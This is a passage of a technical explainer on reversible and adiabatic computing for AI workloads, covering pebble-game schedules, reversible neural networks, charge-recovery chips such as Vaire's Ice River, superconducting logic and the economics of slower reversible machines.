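| 3 | 5 | 1.83 | **2.33** | 4.33 | 18.3 |
| 4 | 9 | 2.38 | 2.75 | **4.25** | **14.75** |

At λ = 8, the best schedule uses the nine moves of the four-square game and one erasure. It takes 9 + 8 = 17 units to advance the calculation by four steps, or 4.25 units per step. Erasing every old state would take 9 units per step. The four-step block is only slightly better than the three-step block at λ = 8, and the three-step block is better when λ is between 1 and 7.

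Below λ = 1, erasing everything is best, and extra memory saves no energy. Ordinary CMOS chips are in this range. Computing a saved state dissipates the signal energy of every gate that switches, which is normally more than the energy needed to clear the result, so uncomputation would produce more heat than erasing.

More memory saves energy when erasure uses a lot of it. With eight saved states and λ = 50, the best block is 22 steps long and uses 5.6 units of energy per step, about a ninth of the 51 units used when every old state is erased. With the same number of saved states but λ = 5, the schedule with the fewest erasures can use more energy than the one that erases every old state.

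The ratio also depends on speed. In the researchers' physical model, the energy of a reversible move is inversely proportional to its duration, while an erasure always releases at least the Landauer minimum. Slowing the clock therefore raises λ and favors longer blocks. In the limit of a very slow clock, only erasures release heat, and a machine with P saved states needs one erasure every 2^(P−2) steps. Ten saved states would reduce the heat to 1/256 of what erasing every state releases.

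The theorem assumes that the calculation is a single chain of equally large states, each computed from the one before. Many programs have parts that can run and be cleared independently, so better schedules may be possible. But the model leaves out the energy needed to move data, store bits and drive the clock. Saved states take up space and have to be moved, so a real machine would gain less from extra memory than the formula implies.

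### Matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in AI models is matrix multiplication, which suits reversible computing well. Each entry of the result is a sum of products. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion products, and a machine that saved its whole history would have to store all of them.

*An Efficient Reversible Algorithm for Linear Regression* (Demaine, Lynch and Sun, 2021) avoids this by treating each entry as a separate calculation. The machine computes a product in a temporary cell, adds it to the running total, and then repeats the multiplication to clear the cell. It has to keep the two original matrices and the result, but none of the billion products. The method performs each multiplication four times. With exact integer arithmetic, two would be enough, because the running total can serve as the output instead of being copied and uncomputed.

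Other algorithms are harder to adapt. The textbook method for inverting a matrix repeatedly overwrites whole rows, so saving its history would take memory proportional to n³ for an n-by-n matrix. Demaine and colleagues reordered the work so that each row collects all its changes at once, which brings the memory back to about n². But their version can't compare and swap partly processed rows, which is the usual way to limit rounding errors. Their technique also doesn't carry over directly to Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies large matrices using fewer multiplications than the standard method.

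The individual multiplications also produce intermediate bits. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) puts a 32-bit multiplication at about 1,000 gates. A reversible multiplier would have to uncompute most of those gates' outputs, so each multiplication adds its own overhead to that of the matrix operation.

### Reversible neural networks

A neural network passes numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. Each layer typically multiplies them by a matrix of learned weights and then applies a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. That function loses information, so a machine generally needs a layer's input to uncompute its output. A standard network therefore corresponds to a line of squares in the pebble game. By Knill's figures, a 64-layer network would take 127 layer computations if the machine saved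 every layer's output, or 531 if it had room for only seven.

Some networks avoid this problem by design. *The Reversible Residual Network* (2017) splits the activations into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and changes one half at a time:

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)
y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

The inputs can then be recovered from the outputs:

x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁)
x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂)

F and G can be any functions, including ones that lose information. A reversible computer could compute F(x₂) in scratch memory, add it to x₁, and then uncompute F. It would evaluate each function twice, however deep the network, and need scratch memory for only one layer at a time. Demaine and colleagues noted in 2021 that such networks, as they stand, are not reversible enough for reversible computing, because the calculations inside F and G still erase bits. They listed deep neural networks among the problems that still lacked efficient reversible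 algorithms.

Researchers have developed these networks for a different purpose, to save memory during training on ordinary chips. Training adjusts the weights by working backward through the layers, which requires each layer's activations. A reversible network can reconstruct these activations, so it doesn't have to store them all as a standard network does.

In *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025), Gal, Eliasof and colleagues applied the idea to language models. In one of their designs, each new state is the state from two layers earlier plus a function of the current one, so any two neighboring states are enough to recover the one before. The memory for activations therefore no longer grows with the number of layers. Reconstruction typically adds 30–50% to the computation, but the freed memory allows larger batches, which can shorten training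 overall. At the modest sizes tested, the reversible models performed as well as standard ones or better. Gal and colleagues also made existing models reversible with a small amount of further training. *RevFFN* (2025) uses a similar two-part design to fine-tune mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their weights for each piece of text, and cuts peak memory roughly in half.

The approach has since been used to train much larger models. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) reports training a mixture-of-experts model with about 119 billion weights, 5.9 billion of them active at a time, on a single machine with eight graphics chips. Reversible layers kept the memory for activations from growing with depth, and compressed weights provided much of the remaining saving. Shravan did not compare the model with an equivalent non-reversible one, because such a model would not have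 fitted on the machine.

None of this reduces the energy used by the arithmetic. The chips still erase bits, and they have to do extra work to reconstruct activations. But the experiments suggest that making the layers reversible doesn't have to make a language model worse, which removes one possible objection to running such models on reversible hardware.

Rounding would be a greater problem on a reversible chip than on an ordinary one. *The Reversible Residual Network* notes that standard 32-bit arithmetic can accumulate errors when reconstructing activations. A small error may do little harm on an ordinary chip, but on a reversible one, a subtraction that fails to cancel exactly leaves unwanted bits in the scratch memory that the machine would have to erase. Exact integer arithmetic would avoid this.

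Training also discards information by its nature. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) points out that training ideally leads from any starting weights to the same final ones, which is a many-to-one map. In the common method it studies, each step multiplies a running average of past changes by a number below 1, such as 0.9. This pushes the lowest-order bits out of memory, and running the training backward would require storing them.

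The number of bits lost is small. Multiplying by 0.9 shrinks the range of possible values to nine-tenths, which loses log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits per weight. For a billion weights and 100,000 training steps, the total is about 1.5 × 10¹³ bits, or 1.9 terabytes. Erasing them would release about 4 × 10⁻⁸ joules at the Landauer limit, and about 4 millijoules at 100,000 times the limit. A reversible machine could therefore erase these bits without releasing much heat, as long as it uncomputed the far larger number of intermediate results rather than erasing them.

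## Has reversible hardware been shown to save energy?

Experimental chips have saved energy by recovering charge, but the savings so far are small. Vaire Computing's Ice River chip used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. No room-temperature reversible chip appears to have used less energy than a well-designed ordinary chip when the whole system is counted. In theory, gradual charging could cut the energy loss a hundredfold or more, but leakage, discarded bits and the power supply limit the savings in practice.

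### The physics of gradual charging

An abrupt switch loses ½CV². Suppose that the supply instead rises steadily from 0 to V over a time τ much longer than RC. The capacitor's voltage follows just behind, so the current stays close to CV/τ. The heat is the current squared, times the resistance, times the duration:

(CV/τ)² × R × τ = (RC/τ)CV²

The loss now depends on resistance, and a slower ramp loses less energy. With a resistance of 10 kilohms and a capacitance of 1 femtofarad, RC is 10 picoseconds. A ramp lasting 1 nanosecond then loses 1% of CV², about a fiftieth of the loss from abrupt charging. If the supply voltage then falls at the same gradual rate, the charge flows back into the supply with the same small loss.

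The exact formula for a ramp of any length is

(RC/τ)CV² × [1 − (RC/τ)(1 − e^(−τ/RC))]

which becomes ½CV² when the ramp is instantaneous. A ramp of only 2RC already loses 1.8 times less than an abrupt switch.

Halving the speed halves both the energy per operation and the number of operations per second, so power falls to a quarter. Hannah Earley, Vaire's cofounder and chief technology officer, told FirstPrinciples that a clock running at half speed uses a quarter of the energy, which is correct per second but not per operation.

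Leakage limits how slow a ramp can usefully be. A switched-off transistor passes a small current I_off, which wastes V × I_off × τ during the ramp. A switched-on transistor that passes a current I_on has a resistance of roughly V/I_on. Adding the two losses gives

E = C²V³/(I_on τ) + V I_off τ

The first term falls as the ramp lengthens and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where they are equal, at τ = RC√(I_on/I_off), and the loss there is

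E = 2CV²√(I_off/I_on)

The abrupt loss of ½CV² is larger by a factor of ¼√(I_on/I_off), which is therefore the greatest possible saving.

| On/off current ratio | Best ramp, if RC is 10 picoseconds | Greatest saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1 nanosecond | 25 times |
| 10⁶ | 10 nanoseconds | 250 times |
| 10⁸ | 100 nanoseconds | 2,500 times |

Real circuits also leak while they hold their charge, so they save somewhat less. The table shows why designers of adiabatic chips care more about low leakage than about fast transistors. Cutting leakage by a factor of 100 allows ten times the saving, but the circuit has to run at a tenth of the speed to achieve it.

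These factors compare one adiabatic charge with one abrupt charge, which favors the adiabatic circuit. An ordinary gate loses switching energy only when its output changes, but Thornton points out that an adiabatic gate charges from its supply on every clock cycle. If an ordinary gate goes through a full charge and discharge in one cycle out of ten, an adiabatic gate of the same capacitance must avoid 90% of the abrupt-charging loss in each cycle to match it. Most adiabatic designs also carry each signal on two wires, one for the bit and one for its opposite, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. Thornton adds that an energy figure for an adiabatic circuit is meaningless without its speed, since running any such circuit more slowly can lower the figure.

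### Why a discarded bit costs so much

In a logic gate, the inputs control the path that returns charge to the supply. When the inputs a and b of an adiabatic AND gate are both 1, two transistors in series connect the output wire to a ramped supply, and the wire rises with the supply to V. If a and b are still 1 when the supply ramps down, the charge returns to the supply. But if a changes to 0 first, one transistor turns off and the charge stays on the wire. When the gate next connects that wire to a supply at 0, the charge flows out abruptly and ½CV² of energy becomes heat.

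The circuit must therefore keep a and b until it has cleared the output, or recover enough information from later results to reopen the path. Either way, it uncomputes the output. *Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier* (Hänninen, Lu and colleagues, 2013) reports simulations of a multiplier that takes the first approach. It uses a method called Bennett clocking, in which the power supplies switch on one stage at a time and then off in reverse order, so each stage's inputs remain until its output has been cleared.

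Even a few abrupt discharges limit the energy savings. If 5% of a circuit's wires discharge abruptly in each cycle, the circuit can cut its energy use by at most a factor of 20, however slowly it runs.

Transistors can also leave charge on a wire. In many published designs, the transistor that returns the charge switches off before the wire is empty, perhaps at 0.3 volts. With a 1-volt supply, the energy left on the wire, ½C(0.3)², is 4.5% of the CV² that an ordinary gate loses in a full cycle, which limits the saving to a factor of 22. Engineers call such circuits quasi-adiabatic. Running them more slowly does not reduce this part of their losses.

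### Five decades of prototypes

In 1977, Konstantin Likharev, a physicist then at Moscow State University, proposed a reversible device called the parametric quantron. It was a superconducting loop in which a control current would gradually turn one energy valley into two and back again.

Work on ordinary transistors came later. In 1984 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, recommended using reversible logic to reduce chips' energy use. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then paid for a test chip. At MIT in the 1990s, Saed Younis and Thomas Knight designed CMOS circuits that recover their charge. In one version, both supply lines start at half the full voltage, move apart gradually to compute, and come back together to recover the charge. Knight's students, among them Michael Frank, later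 built several reversible chips, including a processor called Pendulum.

The MIT chips computed correctly but did not necessarily draw less power from the wall. Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025) explains that the external power supply lost the energy the circuits had recovered.

Thomas Theis, a longtime IBM physicist, recalls that researchers in the 1990s found such CMOS circuits no better than ordinary circuits designed for low power. That is a demanding comparison, because an ordinary circuit that is allowed to run slowly can also save energy by using a lower voltage. Frank replies that many of the designs tested were only quasi-adiabatic, since a circuit that is not logically reversible always loses some energy abruptly. This explains why those designs fell short, but does not show that fully adiabatic ones would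 have done better.

Frank later developed circuit families meant to remove the remaining losses. The first, 2LAL, passes signals only through pairs of transistors that together conduct both high and low voltages fully, so no charge is left behind at a transistor's threshold voltage. In a later version, S2LAL, every wire is always connected to a supply, which prevents leakage from shifting the wire's voltage.

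DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, counts about a dozen programs that have made adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none was complex enough for a commercial product. DeBenedictis calls this a potential "infinite loop", in which each new program raises money, reaches the same milestone and stops.

### The power supply

DeBenedictis blames the inductor. The charge leaving a wire has to go to something that can send it back, usually a resonator, in which an inductor and the chip's own capacitance pass energy back and forth, much as a pendulum trades height for speed. A reversible chip draws about as much current from its resonator as an ordinary chip draws from its supply. The saving appears only in the energy needed to keep the resonator going.

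Engineers rate a resonator by its quality factor Q, which is 2π times the oscillating energy divided by the energy lost per cycle. If the voltage swings smoothly between 0 and V, the oscillating energy is ⅛CV², so the loss per cycle is

(2π/Q) × ⅛CV² = (π/4Q)CV²

An ordinary circuit that charged and emptied the same wires would lose CV². The saving therefore cannot exceed a factor of 4Q/π, or about 1.3Q, even with perfect transistors. Inductors built into chips typically have a Q of around 10, which limits the saving to a factor of about 13. Separate inductors can do better, but the connections to them add losses, and a large chip would need to move very large currents through them every clock cycle.

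### Ice River

Vaire, a London company founded in 2021, designed the Ice River chip to test the logic and the power supply together, and had it made in a 22-nanometer process. Frank told Science News that it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with a resonant supply on board. The supply produces a trapezoidal wave, which rises in a straight line, holds and then falls. Passive wiring carries the wave to the circuits, because the amplifiers that boost an ordinary clock signal would waste the energy the chip is meant to save. The logic consists of adders and shift registers, which move bits along a row of cells.

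The most detailed figures come from Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarizes a report in the trade publication EE Times. The chip ran at a data frequency of 500 megahertz. Its "energy-recovery factor", where any value above 1 means a saving, was 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. If the factor is the energy used with a conventional driver divided by the energy used with the resonator, the fraction saved is 1 minus the factor's reciprocal.

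| Circuit | Evidence | Factor | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonator | Simulation | 2 | 50% |
| Resonator driving capacitors | Measurement | 1.77 | 44% |
| Resonator driving an adder | Measurement | 1.41 | 29% |

This explains why press reports give different figures. The "50 percent" dates from before anyone had tested the chip. *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI says initial tests show* (Kahn, 2025) and *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* (Clarke) both reported that it came from computer simulations of the resonator. The "30 percent" in Science News matches the figure for the adder.

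Quantum Zeitgeist is unreliable on some details. It dates the announcement to 9 March 2025, but Kahn reported in May that the chips were still on their way from the factories, and Science News dates the test to August. It also reports that the chip reclaims 1.77 times the energy a conventional circuit would dissipate, which is impossible if the two circuits handle the same energy. The adder's factor agrees with the independently reported 30%, which supports the reading in the table.

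Ice River's comparison does seem to include the power supply, since it is based on the power the resonator dissipated, so the main criticism of the MIT chips doesn't apply. The baseline is less convincing. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, it was a standard driver producing a square wave, so the voltage switched abruptly. If this driver fed the same reversible adder, the test shows how much the resonator saves but not how the adder compares with a conventional one. A reversible adder may have more transistors and charge its wires more often than a conventional one.

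Neal Anderson, an engineer at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, proposed a stricter test before the results came in. He told Kahn that a chip with reversible circuits and reversible clocking would be a significant step if it beat a conventional chip doing the same computation in a standard circuit style. The Science News report of 30% less energy than "a regular chip" suggests that the adder passed this test, but the account of a square-wave driver suggests a weaker result. None of these reports gives the adder's energy in joules, which would settle whether it passed.

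Earley told Clarke that Vaire had put most of its effort into the resonator and intentionally left the logic "relatively simple and unoptimized". The adder is therefore a poor guide to what reversible logic could eventually do. For now, a saving of 29% is slightly less than the industry's target for one generation of ordinary transistors. Vaire aims to focus on the logic in a second chip and approach competitive power, performance and area.

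Vaire does not appear to have published measurements from that second chip. In November 2026 its website listed the year's press coverage and an award for Earley, but no new results. In April, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept, not a commercial product. DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still had a challenge ahead.

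### An adiabatic neural network

A chip from the University of Edinburgh shows larger savings on a narrower task. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that recognizes whether an arrow in an 8-by-8 black-and-white image points up, down, left or right. The network has 12 neurons in its first layer, four in its second, and 816 connections. The team had the chip made in an old 130-nanometer process and ran it at 1 megahertz.

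The size of each capacitor represents the weight of one connection. An input bit of 1 connects its capacitor to a supply whose voltage rises smoothly, and the combined charge sets a voltage that represents the neuron's weighted sum. A comparator then turns this voltage into a single output bit. The inputs stay fixed until the supply voltage has fallen again, so nearly all the capacitors' charge can flow back to the supply.

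The chip is adiabatic but not logically reversible. This does little harm because the circuit makes only 16 irreversible decisions for 816 connections, and each decision happens in a separate comparator that does not disturb the charge on the capacitors. The chip is a hardware counterpart of the semi-reversible algorithms that Demaine and colleagues studied.

Raghav and colleagues made ten chips and tested five of them on 4,078 images. The software version of the network classified 98.65% of the images correctly, and the chips' average scores were between 0.84 and 2.18 percentage points lower.

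To measure energy, the team charged a storage capacitor once, ran the same image repeatedly, and recorded how far the capacitor's voltage fell. After 30 runs, the measured energy was 2.1 times lower than in a simulation of a conventional version, and after 500 runs it was 6.8 times lower. But the supply voltage drops as the capacitor drains, and a lower voltage reduces the energy any circuit uses. The conventional version had a constant supply voltage, so part of the 6.8-fold saving comes from the lower voltage, not from recovered charge.

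The 2.1-fold figure also excludes the loss in the power supply, which the team measured separately and subtracted. The simulations include both versions of the calculation, and the table gives averages over four images and 30 runs.

| Simulated circuit | Energy per classification | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 43 picojoules | – |
| Adiabatic, without power-supply loss | 16 picojoules | 2.7 times |
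| Adiabatic, with power-supply loss | 24 picojoules | 1.8 times |

Counting the power supply's energy use removes more than half of the gain above break-even. The team multiplied the measured energy by two-thirds because the test equipment generated three supply pulses per classification and the network needed only two. This adjustment is reasonable for estimating what a better controller could achieve, but without it the measured saving would be a factor of 1.4. The figures also leave out the comparators, which run on an ordinary supply.

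However, the simulated conventional circuit did not include the stray capacitance of a physical layout, so a real one would probably use more energy than the table shows. On balance, the experiment is good evidence that charge recovery works in a complete neural network, and weaker evidence of how much energy it saves.

### Tools and inductors proposed in 2026

Designers still lay out most adiabatic circuits by hand, which makes large ones impractical. Thornton's RENESIS program, released in August 2026, automatically converts ordinary circuits into adiabatic ones from any of eight circuit families. After each change, it checks that the new circuit still computes the same function.

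The program aims to minimize the charge that moves in each cycle rather than the number of gates. A circuit with more gates can use less energy if its signals control fewer transistors, because each transistor that a signal controls adds capacitance to that signal's wire. Thornton also found that circuits optimized for quantum computers, the usual target of reversible design software, can be wasteful in adiabatic CMOS.

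Thornton tested RENESIS on 20 circuits that had not been used to develop it. Optional optimization steps improved 15 of the 19 that gave a result, and the median circuit's energy fell to 91% of the program's default version. These figures come from an energy model, compare one adiabatic design with another, and leave out losses in generating the supply waveforms. RENESIS makes reversible chips easier to design, but the results provide no evidence that these chips use less energy than ordinary ones. Thornton expects the approach to suit repetitive calculations, with conventional logic handling control, and considers a general-purpose adiabatic processor unlikely.

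DeBenedictis's proposal covers the power supply, which RENESIS leaves out. An ordinary inductor stores energy in a magnetic field that spreads into the space around it. A kinetic inductor is a thin superconducting wire that stores energy in the motion of its charge carriers, so it can be much smaller. It also has almost no resistance, so it avoids the main loss in an ordinary coil.

The calculation starts from a niobium process that already exists. A wire one micrometer wide can carry 2.5 milliamperes, and each square of the film has an inductance of 8.5 picohenries. The energy it can store per square micrometer is

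½ × 8.5 × 10⁻¹² × (2.5 × 10⁻³)² = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules

A layer covering 16 square millimeters could therefore hold about 0.43 nanojoules. Supplying that energy a billion times a second amounts to 425 milliwatts. Horse Ridge, a chip of that size that controls quantum computers at 4 kelvin, uses between 10 and 165 milliwatts, so one layer would be enough. An AI chip such as NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

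The proposal rests on calculation and circuit simulation, and DeBenedictis has not built the chip. It needs a superconductor and therefore refrigeration, so it is most attractive for circuits that have to be cold anyway. Adiabatic logic also suits those circuits because its gradual voltage changes create less electrical noise near the sensitive quantum components.

### Superconducting logic and the cost of cooling

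Circuits made entirely from superconductors have achieved far lower switching energies than CMOS. The most developed adiabatic kind is the adiabatic quantum flux parametron, or AQFP. Each gate is a small superconducting loop whose energy landscape changes gradually from one valley to two, much as in Likharev's 1977 device. A weak input current tilts the landscape, which determines the valley the gate settles in.

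In slides from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Johnson (2026) gives about 10⁻²¹ joules per bit operation for AQFP at 4 kelvin. This is about a third of the Landauer limit at room temperature but about 25 times the limit at 4.2 kelvin (4.0 × 10⁻²³ joules). Most AQFP circuits are also irreversible, because they usually consist of majority gates, which discard information by outputting only the value that most of their inputs share.

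Other superconducting devices have moved bits while dissipating less energy than the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, at their operating temperature. In one shift register, magnetic vortices traveled around a closed loop, and each step dissipated less than this limit at frequencies up to about 1.4 gigahertz. This is consistent with Landauer's principle because shifting a bit erases nothing, and it shows that the limit does not prevent fast reversible operations. A second register, with devices intended for reversible logic, needed about 16 times kT ln 2 per step because the vortices moved unevenly between its sections.

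A single vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current around a thin line of magnetic field, can also serve as a memory cell. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) studied vortices in a niobium film 55 nanometers thick at 4.2 kelvin. Imperfections in the film hold a vortex in place, and where two imperfections lie a few nanometers apart, the vortex has two positions that can represent 0 and 1.

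The team pushed a vortex back and forth with an alternating current and tracked it with a magnetic sensor that could detect movements of less than a nanometer. When the vortex has to jump over a barrier, its motion lags behind the force, and the size of the lag gives the work done in each cycle. For one pair of positions, a full cycle took as little work as four times the Landauer limit.

The reported figure of about five times the limit for erasing a bit comes from a simulation, not from this measurement. The experiment required a continuous rhythm, so it could not truly erase a random bit. Fridman and colleagues therefore simulated the erasure at 150 kilohertz, using a model that matched their measurements. They expect a figure of about ten times the limit at speeds up to 250 megahertz, far faster than their equipment could test.

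The cell that took the least work to operate is also a poor memory. Its vortex jumped between the two positions by itself roughly 7,000 times a second, so the cell would lose a bit in a fraction of a millisecond. This rate implies a barrier of about 19 kT, assuming, as the team did, 10¹² attempts per second. Another cell had a barrier of about 41 kT and would hold a bit for days, but moving its vortex took more work. In the cells that lost bits quickly, moving the vortex slowly could take less work than the Landauer limit, because the vortex had time to become random again and reabsorb heat from its surroundings.

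Cooling multiplies all of these energies. Even an ideal refrigerator working between 4.2 and 300 kelvin uses (300 − 4.2)/4.2, or about 70, joules to remove one joule of heat, and it releases about 71 joules into the room. Practical refrigerators at this temperature often need several hundred to a thousand joules per joule removed. The table uses 1,000.

| Operation | Energy at 4 kelvin | With ideal cooling | With practical cooling |
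|---|---|---|---|
| AQFP bit operation | 10⁻²¹ J | 7 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Vortex erasure (simulated) | 2 × 10⁻²² J | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |

A loaded CMOS signal is projected to use 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules in about 2030. An AQFP operation would still use about 200 times less energy, including the energy for practical cooling. *Superconducting Microprocessors?* (2021) describes a similar advantage for a Japanese AQFP processor, a 2.5-gigahertz prototype that uses 80 times less energy than its semiconductor counterpart, including cooling.

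This is a much larger saving than any adiabatic CMOS chip has demonstrated, but it applies to a different kind of machine. Superconducting circuits are far less dense than CMOS, and Johnson's slides describe a new manufacturing process aimed mainly at packing them more closely. The refrigerator also uses power when the circuits are idle, so the advantage depends on having enough cold logic to use its cooling capacity.

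The vortex memory's apparent advantage shrinks more when cooling is included. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reported a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips and noted that refrigeration reduces it considerably. Compared with the projected CMOS signal, the advantage is about a million-fold before cooling, about 14,000-fold with ideal cooling and about 1,000-fold with practical cooling. These figures exclude the circuits needed to control and read the vortex.

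## When would a slower reversible machine be worth building?

Adiabatic circuits save energy only by running slowly, so a buyer needs more of them to do the same work in the same time. Building them makes sense when energy is expensive compared with chips, or when a site cannot supply more power or remove more heat.

### Chips cost more than electricity

Halving an adiabatic chip's clock speed cuts its power to a quarter, so two half-speed chips do the work of one full-speed chip on half the power. However, von Hippel (2025) notes in *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* that this requires buying a second chip.

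At 2023 prices, that second chip cost far more than it could save. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000 and its electricity at about $3,000, based on 700 watts for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose a reversible chip matched the H100 in price, and in speed and power at full clock.

| Equipment for the same work | Hardware | Electricity | Total |
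|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chip at full speed | $30,000 | $3,000 | $33,000 |
| 2 chips at half speed | $60,000 | $1,500 | $61,500 |
| 10 chips at a tenth of the speed | $300,000 | $300 | $300,300 |

If a reversible machine's hardware costs H and its electricity costs E at full speed, running it s times slower costs sH + E/s for the same work. This total is lowest at s = √(E/H), so slowing down saves money only if electricity costs more than hardware. Halving the speed saves money only if electricity costs more than twice as much as hardware. For the H100, electricity cost a tenth as much as hardware.

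Chips in 2026 use more power, which strengthens the case for slower reversible ones. Running at its maximum of 2,300 watts for five years, NVIDIA's Rubin would use about 100,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $10,000 at the same rate. A reversible equivalent would still have to cost less than $10,000, a third of the H100's 2023 price, for any slowdown to be worthwhile.

A chip's purchase price includes the chipmaker's profit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* notes that the cost of a chip's electricity is becoming comparable to the cost of manufacturing it, which excludes that profit. A company that makes its own chips would therefore have reason to slow them down sooner than one that buys them.

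Frank (2021), in *Perfectly Adiabatic CMOS Logic*, makes the long-run case for slow machines with a similar formula:

cost per operation = (price of energy × energy lost) + (price of hardware × size × delay)

Here the price of hardware is spread over its useful life, and the delay is how long one operation occupies a circuit element. For an ordinary computer, the Landauer limit sets a minimum for the first term. Frank sees no comparable minimum for the price of hardware, which could keep falling as manufacturing improves and machines last longer. A reversible machine could then use more and more hardware at lower and lower speeds. The table applies this to the H100 example, with the cost of electricity at full speed fixed at $3,000.

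| Hardware price | Total for ordinary chip | Best slowdown for reversible chip | Total for reversible chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $33,000 | None | $33,000 |
| $3,000 | $6,000 | None | $6,000 |
| $300 | $3,300 | 3.2 times | $1,900 |
| $30 | $3,030 | 10 times | $600 |

Hardware would have to become more than ten times cheaper for the same performance before the reversible chip saved any money. Ordinary chips can also become more efficient in the meantime. If they reached their estimated ceiling of a 207-fold improvement, the $3,000 of electricity would fall to about $15.

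### When a site runs out of power

A slower reversible machine could be worth building if a data center cannot get more electricity. Reversible chips at half speed use a quarter of the power each, so the site can run four times as many and do twice the work. A 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips at full speed could run 160,000 at half speed, which would do the work of 80,000 at full speed. Slowing ordinary chips at a fixed voltage doesn't increase the work a site can do, because their energy per operation stays the same.

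This is an expensive way to double output. The owner would have to buy three more chips for each one already in place, while with a larger power supply, one more would be enough. At H100 prices, the slow machine is cheaper only if supplying another 700 watts for five years would cost more than two chips, or $60,000, which is 20 times the price of the electricity itself. An owner might accept the extra expense if a new grid connection would take years, or for a phone or a satellite, which may have no way to get more power.

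A reversible chip also has to beat ordinary chips that run slowly at a lower voltage. In simulations by Frank and Edwards, such chips gained up to 25-fold in efficiency.

### Heat, stacking and size

Heat removal limits a machine much as a fixed power supply does, and this limit matters most in stacked chips. Adding layers adds transistors, but the heat still has to leave through the same outer surface. If that surface can remove the heat from only one ordinary layer running at full speed, a stack of 100 ordinary layers can do no more computing than that one layer.

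If 100 reversible layers together release only as much heat as one layer at full speed, each can run at a tenth of full speed. Together they do ten times the work of that one layer. In general, N layers do √N times as much. Quanta Magazine points out that packing chips closely also reduces the time spent moving data between them. Leakage eventually ends the gain, because every layer leaks even when it runs slowly. Frank and Edwards found that adiabatic circuits lose their scaling advantage once leakage accounts for most of their power.

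Vaire's cofounder Hannah Earley extended this reasoning to machines of any size in *Engines of Parsimony* (2020). In a sphere of radius R full of computing elements, the surface area grows as R² and limits how much power can enter and how much heat can leave. An irreversible machine releases at least a fixed amount of heat per operation, so its total speed can also grow only as R². In a large sphere, most of the interior would have to stay idle.

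For a reversible machine with N elements, each taking r steps per second, the heat is proportional to Nr². If the surface can remove heat at a rate P, then r can be at most proportional to √(P/N), which gives

total speed = Nr ∝ √(PN)

P grows with the surface area and N with the volume, so total speed grows as √(R² × R³) = R^2.5. Making the sphere 100 times wider makes an irreversible machine 10,000 times faster and a reversible one 100,000 times faster, although each element of the reversible machine takes ten times as long per step. Earley derives the same law for quantum and molecular machines and argues that no sustained computation can do better, which strengthens an earlier result by Frank.

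The law describes how speed grows with size, but a reversible machine of a given size may still be no faster than an irreversible one. Earley's example is a sphere one meter in radius, made of molecular parts 10 nanometers across that each take one random step per second. If the surface can shed 500 watts per square meter, about 70% of the steps can go forward and 30% backward, for a net 1.7 × 10²⁴ steps per second. With the same cooling at room temperature, an ideal irreversible machine could erase 2.2 × 10²⁴ bits per second at the Landauer limit, so the reversible machine would not be ahead. If its parts moved 100 times faster, its net rate would be ten times higher and it would be ahead. Both machines are far beyond CMOS, which could make only about 3 × 10¹⁹ switches per second on the same power with the signal energy projected for 2030.

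Earley also notes that random errors, such as damage from radioactive decay, occur throughout the volume, and that correcting them releases heat. In a large enough machine, this heat would use up the cooling capacity, and the R² law would apply again. The analysis also treats the elements as independent, but Earley warns that the overhead of communication and shared resources is "quite significant, even prohibitive", and in the worst case molecular machines would lose their scaling advantage altogether.

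### Work that cannot wait

Slow machines need work that they can divide among many processors. Konopik, Korten and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time parallelizable computing*, calculated what happens when a computer must finish N irreversible operations by a deadline. They start from the same kind of formula as for a single slow erasure, where τ is the duration of one operation:

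W = kT ln 2 + a/τ

If one processor has to do all N operations in a total time t, it has only t/N for each, so the energy per operation is kT ln 2 + aN/t, where a is a constant that depends on the hardware. This energy rises with the size of the problem. With one processor for every operation, each can take the whole time t, and the energy per operation stays at kT ln 2 + a/t however large the problem is.

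In this model, making the machine reversible removes only the kT ln 2 term, so slowing down and adding processors would save nearly all the energy without reversible logic. But ordinary CMOS does not follow the formula, because abrupt switching at a given voltage loses ½CV² at any clock speed. Konopik and colleagues estimated a from one Intel processor running at about 1 gigahertz, then extrapolated to one operation per second, where the formula gives only about ten times the Landauer limit. A CMOS circuit can come near what the formula predicts only with adiabatic switching, which requires uncomputation.

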